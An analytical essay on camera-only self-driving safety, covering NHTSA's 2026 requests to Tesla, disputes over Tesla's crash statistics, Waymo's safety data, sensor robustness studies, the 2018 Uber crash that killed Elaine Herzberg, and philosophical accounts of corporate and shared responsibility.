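A warning system that catches more real problems usually raises more false alarms. Suppose glare blinds the cameras on 100 of every 100,000 trips. A sensitive detector catches 90 of these but also goes off on 1% of the other trips, which adds 999 false alarms. Only about 8% of its alerts are real, so drivers will soon learn to ignore them. A stricter detector catches 60 and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the other trips, or about 100, so about 38% of its alerts are real. But it misses 40 dangerous trips, while the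 sensitive one misses 10. A company has a reason to choose the stricter detector if it wants its customers to enjoy a smooth drive, and also if it sincerely wants them to take each warning seriously.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to hand over

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the numbers of correct and false detections, which would show where Tesla set this balance. It also asked what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

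The fourth request concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave NHTSA during the first phase. The agency calls it "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It asks for all the emails and meeting notes about the document, the tests behind it, and an explanation of how the document relates to design changes.

Electrek thinks the document almost certainly contains a Tesla analysis showing that radar catches things the cameras miss, but it is guessing from a three-word title. An engineer might have given the same title to an appeal to keep radar, a collection of cases in which radar had prevented a crash, or a paper that set out an argument in order to rebut it. The agency's interest is better evidence than the title, because its investigators have read the document. But investigators ask for many documents that turn out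 not to matter, and even a strong internal case for radar in 2021 would have been one side of a debate in which Tesla decided against radar.

The fifth request may prove more useful. NHTSA wants whatever testing Tesla did in poor visibility before and after it switched to cameras alone, with comparisons between versions of the system. It also asks what Tesla means by "regressions", which engineers usually use to mean things a new version does worse than the old one. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that Tesla also turned radar off in older cars that had it. This puts Tesla in an unusually good position to answer, because it could compare the same cars on the same roads before and after, provided it allowed for other software changes.

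For every relevant design change, NHTSA asks Tesla for "the reason(s), and their origin", along with the notes and approvals behind the change. It asks separately what prompted each test, giving a management directive as one possible answer. The agency can use answers about motive without deciding whether a good motive makes a decision right. If a change followed a crash analysis, that is evidence of what Tesla knew about the danger and when. If it came from an executive who wanted fewer interruptions for drivers, investigators have a reason to check whether anybody tested its effect on safety. The agency also asks Tesla to estimate how much each change would reduce crashes and to report how much it did.

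In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert to drivers less conspicuous by changing it from red to yellow and removing the sound. NHTSA wants to know why, and what studies Tesla did of the effect on drivers' ability to take over. Tesla could have had a decent reason, since drivers might have learned to ignore a red light and a chime if most of the alerts were false. But a driver who is looking at the scenery may miss a yellow message when there is no chime to hear.

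The agency also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk. For each one, it asks whether the statement matches the system's intended design and its performance in practice, whether it implies more capability than the system has, and whether Tesla will revise it. Tesla wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a driver asked about texting at the wheel, he answered yes, depending on the traffic. He also shared a video of a man making espresso and reclining his seat while the car drove.

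Outsiders can judge some of these claims without Tesla's files. Tesla's cars have an alert for conditions that degrade the system, so the company evidently doesn't believe the system works equally well in all conditions. A defender could say that "operate" means only that the car keeps going while a human supervises. Drivers may not read it that way, and NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes did not know that the cameras were impaired or that they themselves were supposed to step in. The agency had already raised the subject in 2025, when Tanya Topka, who runs its defects office, asked Tesla about its August statements that an update would reduce the need for driver attention. She requested an answer by the end of September (Topka, 2025).

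Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond to the July letter. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the testing before and after 2021, and the reasons for design changes. The next day NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The answers on the 15 statements and the softened warning were still due in August. There appears to be no public account of what Tesla sent. If Tesla fails to answer fully, it could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million, a little more than half of the *Benavides* verdict.

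### What Tesla keeps confidential

The public may never see the answers. Federal rules let a company ask NHTSA to keep business secrets confidential by filing one complete version and one with the secrets removed. Tesla has used these rules very broadly. In the first phase of the investigation, it claimed confidentiality for one entire response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version existed. InsideEVs reported that Tesla also claimed confidentiality for all its answers to questions about the safety of its robotaxis, including in poor weather. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that when NHTSA sent 21 questions about the Cybercab, Tesla filed a public reply with no information in it.

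Tesla also withholds details of crashes. At least two people have died in crashes involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla blacked out the reasons in its filings. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes for which federal filings list Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as engaged, and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). The Dutch file on the approval of Tesla's system is also sealed, and Tesla had asked the Dutch to promise that its data would never become public, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026).

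Some of this secrecy is defensible, because detailed test results could help a competitor and almost any document might be used against Tesla in the lawsuits it faces. But the reason a system failed to see a stopped truck has little value as a trade secret, and other companies with cars on the same roads could learn from it.

A firm with good results normally has a reason to publish them, so withholding a particular result is usually a bad sign. It is a weaker sign if the firm withholds nearly everything. If Tesla would have claimed confidentiality for "Radar Saves Us" whether the document helped or hurt the company, outsiders can't infer anything about its contents from the claim. But the claim does mean that nobody outside the government can check Tesla's assurances, which is a good reason not to be persuaded by them.

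People who can't read the evidence can still rely on someone who has read it. NHTSA doesn't sell cars, so if it closes the investigation after reading Tesla's tests, that will be real evidence in Tesla's favour. That evidence would be stronger if the agency explained its reasons, because regulators can be short of staff or under political pressure, and without an explanation outsiders have to trust the agency's judgement.

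### Objections inside the company

Electrek repeats press reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, and that Musk overruled them. The engineers' warnings deserve some weight because they were among the people who knew the system best and had little to gain from disagreeing with their boss about an idea he favoured. But the accounts reached the public second-hand, and reporters are more likely to hear from people who lost an argument than from those who agreed with the outcome.

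The warning accurately described how the cars could fail, since glare and airborne dust are among the conditions NHTSA is now investigating. But Musk could accept that cameras can be blinded and still defend removing radar, because his claim was about overall safety. In the private messages that Lambert published, he argued that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", and that the chance of safety was higher with cameras alone. If radar prevented ten crashes in glare and caused fifteen by making cars brake for bridges and road signs, removing it would reduce the total number of crashes, even though the engineers were right that cameras can fail in glare.

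Outsiders can check part of this claim against public complaints. If radar had been the main cause of false braking, drivers of the cars without it should have complained about it less. In February 2022, after 354 complaints in nine months, NHTSA opened an investigation into sudden braking in 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, the period in which Tesla dropped radar. The complaints show that the cameras had not solved the problem, but they don't prove that removing radar made it worse, because Tesla was changing its software at the same time and news reports encourage people to complain.

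Lambert replied to Musk that high-resolution radars already existed, and says Musk did not answer that point. The engineers' objection and Musk's reply could both have been reasonable in 2021, when the alternative was the radar Tesla had.

### Tesla's crash statistics

Tesla publicly answers doubts about its cameras by saying that its cars crash less. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using Full Self-Driving ten times safer than one driven by a human, and Musk has displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA to examine such claims. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), relies heavily on a Reuters investigation. Both senators are critics of Tesla, but anyone can check their main points, which concern arithmetic.

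They object first that Tesla counted only the crashes of its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many crashes that require a tow don't set off an airbag. The federal data also include a count of airbag crashes, which Tesla could have used. They also object that Tesla compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks many modern safety features.

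The other two objections concern crashes that Tesla does not count. It attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, since a driver who grabs the wheel to correct a software mistake may still crash seconds later. Tesla also collects its figures automatically over a mobile connection, so it may miss a crash that destroys the car's communications.

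Such choices can matter a lot. For example, if a company's cars had 15 airbag crashes over a distance in which average cars had 100 tow-away crashes, the company could announce that it had cut crashes by 85%, even though the two figures count different kinds of crashes.

| Correction, each added to the ones above | Company's crashes | Comparison crashes | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 100 | 85% |
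| Count airbag crashes on both sides | 15 | 40 | 63% |
| Compare with cars of the same age | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| Use a 30-second window | 18 | 30 | 40% |
| Add crashes that sent no data | 20 | 30 | 33% |

Tesla's cars still do better after all four corrections. The senators' objections are reasons to disbelieve the size of the advantage Tesla claims, but they do not by themselves show that the system is more dangerous than a human driver. With different numbers in the table, the advantage could disappear.

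The kind of road matters as much. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets because nobody crosses them on foot and all the traffic goes the same way. Suppose human drivers and the software both have one crash per million miles on freeways and three in cities. If 90% of the software's miles are on freeways, it has 1.2 crashes per million miles. Human drivers with 30% of their miles on freeways have 2.4, so the software appears twice as safe although it drives no better.

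Noah Goodall, who studies traffic safety at a state research council in Virginia, made adjustments of this kind to Tesla's early figures for Autopilot, which people used mainly on freeways. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, he found that most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over other Tesla driving disappeared when he adjusted for road type. The rest disappeared when he also adjusted for drivers' age, because Tesla's owners included few of the very young drivers who crash most. Tesla had published so little that Goodall had to estimate both adjustments from other studies, so his result suggests that the advantage was unproven rather than absent. The result also matters less for Full Self-Driving, which owners use in cities too.

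Drivers also decide when to switch the system on. A cautious owner will turn it off in thick fog, and those miles, with any crashes on them, then count as human driving. The software's record therefore includes fewer of the conditions in which a second sensor would matter most. Even in good weather, the record reflects both the software and the person correcting it. If drivers prevent nine out of ten of the crashes it would otherwise have had, the software could have a good supervised record and still be unsafe on its own.

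Federal crash reports can't correct these figures. Companies must report crashes involving driver assistance, but not how far their cars have driven, so an outsider can count the crashes but can't calculate a rate. Markey and Blumenthal add that Tesla is the only company that regularly blacks out the details. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes numerous Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crash, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of it.

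In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, separately for Full Self-Driving, Autopilot and manual driving. With those figures and a complete list of crashes, the agency could calculate its own crash rate. The senators want to require every company to publish its mileage, the severity of crashes, the type of road and the method behind any safety claim it advertises. This would be little extra work for companies, because they must already have the numbers to make the claims.

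### How Waymo's figures were produced

Waymo calculates its own safety record too. In the analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year. Waymo has the same interest as Tesla in a flattering result, so it matters how much of the analysis others can check.

Waymo publishes a list of the crashes it must report to NHTSA, together with the miles its cars have driven in each city. It compares these crashes with those that police recorded in the same areas, rather than with a national average. Its researchers have published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Other people can therefore repeat most of the calculation and check the crashes against the government's copies of the reports, but they can't independently measure the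 miles.

The human crash rate is partly an estimate. Police never hear about many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report even light contact, so the company adjusts the human rate upward. NHTSA has estimated that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. If human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, police record 68 of them, and Waymo's cars have 18, the reduction is 82% with the adjustment and 74% without it. Waymo's cars do far better even against the unadjusted rate.

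Insurance claims are a separate check, since people with damaged cars or injuries have a reason to claim whether or not the police came. In a 2024 study covering 25.3 million miles, Swiss Re, one of the largest companies that insure other insurers, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo. Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent, but the human figures came from Swiss Re's data.

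Neither source provides much evidence about deaths yet. About 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average traffic would have produced about three deaths over Waymo's 270 million miles. A difference of one or two deaths could be luck, so the main evidence for fewer deaths is the drop in less serious crashes, which usually goes with a drop in fatal ones.

Waymo's record deserves more confidence than Tesla's because Waymo has made more of it open to outside checking. A firm's stake in the results doesn't make its statistics useless, since their value also depends on how easily a sceptic could show that they were wrong.

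### Why comparing the two companies does not isolate the sensors

Waymo, which uses lidar and radar, has a better safety record than Tesla, but that does not show that those sensors make cars safer, because the two companies' cars differ in many other ways. Waymo's cars drive in areas that it has mapped in detail, and the maps show where the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights should be. Waymo chooses those areas and can keep its cars out of storms. It also cleans and repairs every car itself, whereas a Tesla may have been driven for a month with dirty glass over its cameras.

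Supervision makes the comparison even harder. Waymo's figures are for cars with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's are mostly for cars with a driver who is supposed to intervene. Those interventions make the software look better than it is, but a driver who stops watching may make the combination worse than either alone. The comparison is fairer in Austin, where both companies run robotaxis, though Tesla's fleet there has been small and had an employee in the car for some of its history.

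Changing one company's sensors would not show whether lidar makes self-driving cars safer, because each company has developed its software around the sensors it uses. If Tesla fitted Waymo's sensors tomorrow and its crashes did not fall, lidar might be useless, or Tesla's software might not have been trained to use it. If Waymo removed its lidar and crashed more, that might only be because its software was developed to rely on lidar. A fair test would need two teams of similar ability to spend years developing cars with different sensors and then drive them on the same roads, and no company has a commercial reason to pay for that.

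Two cheaper experiments could still show some of what cameras miss. Waymo could replay its recordings without the lidar data, find the moments when the car would have missed a person, and let outside researchers choose which recordings to use. Tesla could fit a few hundred cars with lidar, used only to record what the cameras failed to see.

### Tests of cameras with and without other sensors

Consumer Reports, an independent American product-testing organisation, tested the Tesla Model 3 both before and after the car lost its radar. In May 2021 the organisation withdrew its Top Pick endorsement until it could check the new version. It restored the endorsement after testing the car's collision warning and automatic braking. The results support Tesla's statement that its camera-only cars matched the old ones on active safety, at least on an ordinary test track.

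In 2026, in a newer result of the same kind, a recent version of Tesla's Model Y became the first car to pass the government's new tests of driver-assistance features, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. The tests include automatic braking for pedestrians, so cameras alone can evidently meet a demanding public standard for that task. The Next Web (2026) points out that the tests cover the basic features that work while a human drives, not Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Passing shows that a feature can stop for a dummy under specified conditions, but not how it performs in fog.

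In a March 2025 video watched by millions, the YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot, and a car with lidar, towards a child-sized dummy. Both stopped when he shone bright lights at them. In thick artificial fog and behind a heavy curtain of water, the lidar car stopped and the Tesla hit the dummy. The Tesla also drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead, though few drivers will face that situation. Rober tested Autopilot rather than the newer Full Self-Driving software, the lidar car came from a company that makes lidar, and a few runs for a video can't establish how often either system fails. The test does illustrate why Tesla's degradation detection matters, since a car that can't see through fog should slow down or hand control to the driver before it reaches a child.

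Academic researchers have compared sensors more systematically by corrupting their data on purpose. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023), Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested 24 detection programs, some using cameras, some lidar and some both, on data altered by 27 kinds of disturbance, including simulated snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. The camera-only programs were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, and those that combined cameras with lidar held up better. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the sensors than any comparison of companies, because the scenes and disturbances were the same for all the programs.

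But simulated fog may differ from real fog, and lidar has weather problems of its own. For *K-Radar* (2022), Dong-Hee Paek and colleagues collected radar, lidar and camera data in real rain, fog and snow. They found that programs using a detailed modern radar worked much better in bad weather than programs using lidar, which did badly in sleet and heavy snow. This suggests that if Tesla added one sensor for poor visibility, it should be the kind of radar Musk once said he would welcome.

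Tesla has a reasonable reply to all the academic work. The researchers trained their programs on a few hours or days of driving, while Tesla trains on recordings from millions of cars, including many in glare and fog. A larger network trained on more examples may detect a faint shape in fog that a small one misses. Tesla also says that it now reads the raw light counts from its cameras, which it calls "direct photon-counting", and that this eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA closed the first phase of its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the resulting update or which cars had it. But more data cannot recover light that never reached the camera, so in dense enough fog any camera fails and radar does not.

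In its eighth request, the agency asks how far away the system can detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures speed in each. Anyone could use the answers to work out how fast the car can safely drive. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, after half a second to react, needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 miles an hour and 39 metres from 45. If fog cuts the distance at which the cameras recognise a stopped car to 40 metres, the car must not exceed about 45 miles an hour, and must drive slower on a wet road. A tester with a fog machine, a dummy car and a speed gun could then check whether it does.

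## Who inside the firm is responsible

If a test showed that a car drives too fast in fog for its cameras, someone at the company would have to answer for it. But the engineers who trained the software, the managers who set the car's top speed and the executives who dropped radar may each have made only some of the decisions that caused the problem. The same difficulty arose after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a case investigators have described in unusual detail.

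### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 miles an hour. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The only person in the car was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Vasquez spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the drive.

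The sensors worked. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. With maximum braking on that road, the car could have stopped in about two seconds. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and later as a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

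The software recognised that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for nothing. During that second the operator was supposed to act, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. Afterwards the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. It couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown with 0.2 seconds left. If the car had instead braked at once at the hardest rate Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 miles an hour. (Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the real improvement would have been smaller.)

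The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber turned it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Musk's question about radar and cameras, "which one wins?", also applies to the second problem.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's own braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, also found that a standard Volvo avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had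 fixed the conflict that had justified turning off Volvo's system, by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking should take priority in which circumstances.

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the notes easier and that the change let it run more cars. Cruise still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and fired nine. Vasquez was not among them. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance.

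Investigators call her lapse in attention automation complacency. People are bad at watching for failures in a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Uber had no safety division to consider this problem. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience managing safety.

### The missing lidars

A few days after the crash, Reuters reported that Uber had cut the number of lidars on its test cars from seven to one when it replaced its Ford Fusions with Volvos in 2016 (reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Uber Cut Back on Safety Sensors on Volvo Involved in Fatal Accidents*, 2018). A former employee recalled Uber saying it "overdid it" with the sensors on the Fords. When Uber presented the Volvo, its staff pointed to the car's sleeker look. The remaining lidar, on the roof, left a blind zone of about three metres around the car,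 and an executive at the lidar's manufacturer said that avoiding pedestrians at night also required lidars on the sides.

The blind zone that former employees complained about did not explain the crash. Herzberg was far outside it when radar first detected her, and the lidar tracked her almost until the impact, so it would be wrong to blame Uber's decision about the number of sensors. The former employees' other complaint, that Uber had hurried to catch up with Waymo while some of its engineers urged caution, fits the investigators' findings better, since Uber wanted more cars on the road when it removed the second operator. But they had left the company and were speaking after a death, and the NTSB did not say that competition caused the crash.

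### An earlier warning

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, and six other executives and lawyers. The Information obtained the email and reported that Miller had called the software dangerous. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, quotes his claim that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Miller also wrote that some backup drivers seemed to lack proper vetting or training and that Uber rarely dismissed those who repeatedly broke the rules. He proposed putting a second person back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He left Uber that month (SiliconANGLE, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before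 fatal crash*, 2018).

Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. This is a milder record than Robbie Miller described, perhaps because he counted minor damage or damage while a human was driving. Whatever the reason, he had named one of the precautions whose absence investigators later criticised, and people with the power to restore it had five days to read his email.

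A warning is easy to overrate once a disaster has followed. Efrati, the reporter who wrote the story about Robbie Miller, later described a 1,500-word email to Uber's chief executive that few people remember. In it, another manager said that the self-driving unit had made so little progress that someone had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us".

### What the courts did

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 its chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, wrote that her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk (2019) gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prosecutors thought Uber had committed no crime or thought they could not prove one. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to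 Fortune (2019).

Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment on 28 July 2023 (Newsday, 2023) and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone. One of them also argues in LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* that Uber should share the blame, because with nobody else in the car a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that she had one job, to keep her eyes on the road.

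The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against their complacency. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight. The state did not require companies to apply before testing cars with someone at the wheel.

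### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez ended up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces the pattern in two older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge of the reactor's water level, and the plant's managers had left a recurring fault unrepaired. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. They stalled the plane, and 228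 people died. American reporters concentrated on the pilots, though Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors.

Elish describes a case in which a software error caused a radiation machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the machine rather than its operators, probably because the first accident became public only after nearly two years, when investigators had already found the fault. People tend to blame the operator when an accident makes headlines before anyone has examined the system. Within days of Herzberg's death, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible.

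Vasquez had more control than the Air France pilots, so she is a less pure example. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin braking in time. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, taken away the colleague who might have kept her alert, and seldom checked on her. Uber's blame for this does not reduce hers. A jury like the one in *Benavides* must split fault into shares that add up to 100% because the shares decide who pays, but moral blame has no fixed total.

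The idea matters for camera-only cars that still need a supervising driver. If the software warns the driver too late, as NHTSA suspects Tesla's does, the driver has less time to react than Vasquez had, but the law may still treat the driver as the person in control. A company that relies on a human to back up its cameras should therefore have to show that the human can do so.

### Many hands

Dennis Thompson introduced the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they had contributed and what they knew or should have known. In his view, blaming whoever is at the top ignores how little that person may have known, and blaming everyone equally lets the worst offenders hide among the others. He did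 not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues gave the problem a stricter definition in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2012). It arises when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any of its members. Individuals are responsible only if they helped to cause the harm, could have acted otherwise, knew or should have known of the danger, and did something wrong. A group may meet these conditions even though each member fails at least one of them.

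Uber's decisions show how the gap can open.

| Uber's decision | Reason given | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the Volvo's braking | Radar interference and conflicting commands | Uber's software and the operator |
| Delay emergency braking by a second | Fear of false alarms | The operator |
| Use one operator instead of two | Simpler notes, more cars | One person's attention |
| Seldom review cabin video | None that the NTSB recorded | Operators' own discipline |

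The first three decisions had defensible reasons. The first two made the operator the last protection for pedestrians, and the other two weakened that protection. An engineer who chose the one-second delay when every car carried two people might reasonably have relied on both of them, and may not have reconsidered the delay when a manager removed one. The NTSB does not name the people who made these decisions, so we can't tell how many of them knew about the other decisions.

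But somebody should have considered the four decisions together, which is a safety manager's job. Uber's executives chose to run 40 cars in Tempe, with 254 operators, and to leave that job to a head of operations who already had another. So part of the blame that seems to be lost among many people belongs to the executives who made that choice. After Robbie Miller's email of 13 March, seven people could also no longer claim ignorance of the weak supervision, although the email does not seem to have covered the delay in braking.

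### Whether a firm can be to blame

Some philosophers think the firm itself can be responsible for what is left over. Peter French argued for this in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). Every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. When managers follow that structure, their separate acts become an act of the company, done for its own reasons, which may differ from anything its managers personally want. French later added that a company's response to an accident also counts. If it carries on as before, we can treat the harm as something it accepted. By that test Uber did fairly well, because it restored the second operator and the Volvo's braking before it resumed testing.

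Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), set three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand the reasons for and against each option, and have enough control to choose between them. They argue that an organised company can meet all three. If we refused to blame companies, people could organise themselves so that no one was responsible for a serious wrong.

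In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), Manuel Velasquez argued that a person is responsible for an act only if they both formed the intention and carried it out with their own body. A company has no body, so its members carry out whatever it does. He considered talk of a company's intentions a convenient figure of speech. He also worried that a fine on the company falls on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong, while the executives who did the harm keep their jobs.

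The worry is fair, and List and Pettit can share it, because they do not think that blaming a company excuses anyone in it. Velasquez can also blame Uber's executives, as long as he blames them as individuals. The two sides disagree only about cases where each individual behaved acceptably and the result was still bad.

The dispute has had legal consequences. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the bridge had no light to show the captain that they were open, although other captains had asked the company to fit one. The prosecution of the ferry company for manslaughter collapsed in 1990, because English law required proof that an individual senior enough to represent the company was personally guilty. Under a law in force since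 2008, prosecutors no longer have to find one guilty person. A British company is guilty of corporate manslaughter if the way it organises its work causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and its senior managers played a substantial part. Velasquez could accept such a law as a useful incentive, as long as nobody treated it as a moral judgement on the company.

### A vote nobody wins

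List and Pettit's strongest argument is based on how groups reach decisions. Suppose a carmaker will remove radar only if cameras see well enough in ordinary fog and the software will warn drivers in time when the fog gets thicker. Three reviewers examine the evidence.

| Reviewer | Cameras see well enough | Drivers warned in time | Remove radar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
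| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each claim has a two-to-one majority among the reviewers, and together the claims imply that the firm should remove the radar. Yet two of the three reviewers think the radar should stay, and none of them has made a logical error. The firm has to decide whether to follow the majority on each claim, which means removing the radar, or the majority on the conclusion, which means keeping it.

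Suppose the warnings come too late and a car hits someone in thick fog. B and C both opposed removing radar, though only B was right about the warnings. A supported the removal, but had only one vote in three and shared C's crucial mistake. If all three studied the evidence carefully, it is hard to blame any of them. List and Pettit would say that the firm made a judgment most of its reviewers rejected and must answer for it. Pettit has used a similar example in which workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device.

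Velasquez would look at the people who ran the vote. Someone chose the voting rule, and that choice affects safety. Suppose that each reviewer independently judges each claim correctly 80% of the time. If both claims are true, voting claim by claim removes the radar in 80% of cases, and a single vote on removal does so in 70%. If one claim is false, voting claim by claim wrongly removes the radar in about 9% of cases, and the single vote in about 7%. Voting claim by claim is therefore more likely to remove a useless radar, but also more likely to remove a useful one. Whoever adopted that rule should have known this or asked. A manager who already knew how the reviewers leaned could also get the result she wanted by choosing which question to put to them.

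If B and C saw the result and did not point out that most of the reviewers opposed it, they too share the blame for a decision they voted against. The firm alone is then responsible for less than List and Pettit suggest, though it may still have some responsibility of its own if the rule was sensible and nobody saw the tally.

Carmakers rarely settle such questions by a three-person vote, but separate approvals can have the same effect if one team approves the cameras, another approves the alerts, and nobody approves the whole car for use in fog. If the carmaker in the example announces that it removed radar because its cameras cope with fog and its warnings arrive in time, it is reporting the real basis of its decision, even though only A believes both claims.

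### What engineers owe the public

Professional codes give engineers a duty separate from their duty to the company. The code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life, they must notify their employer and any other appropriate authority.

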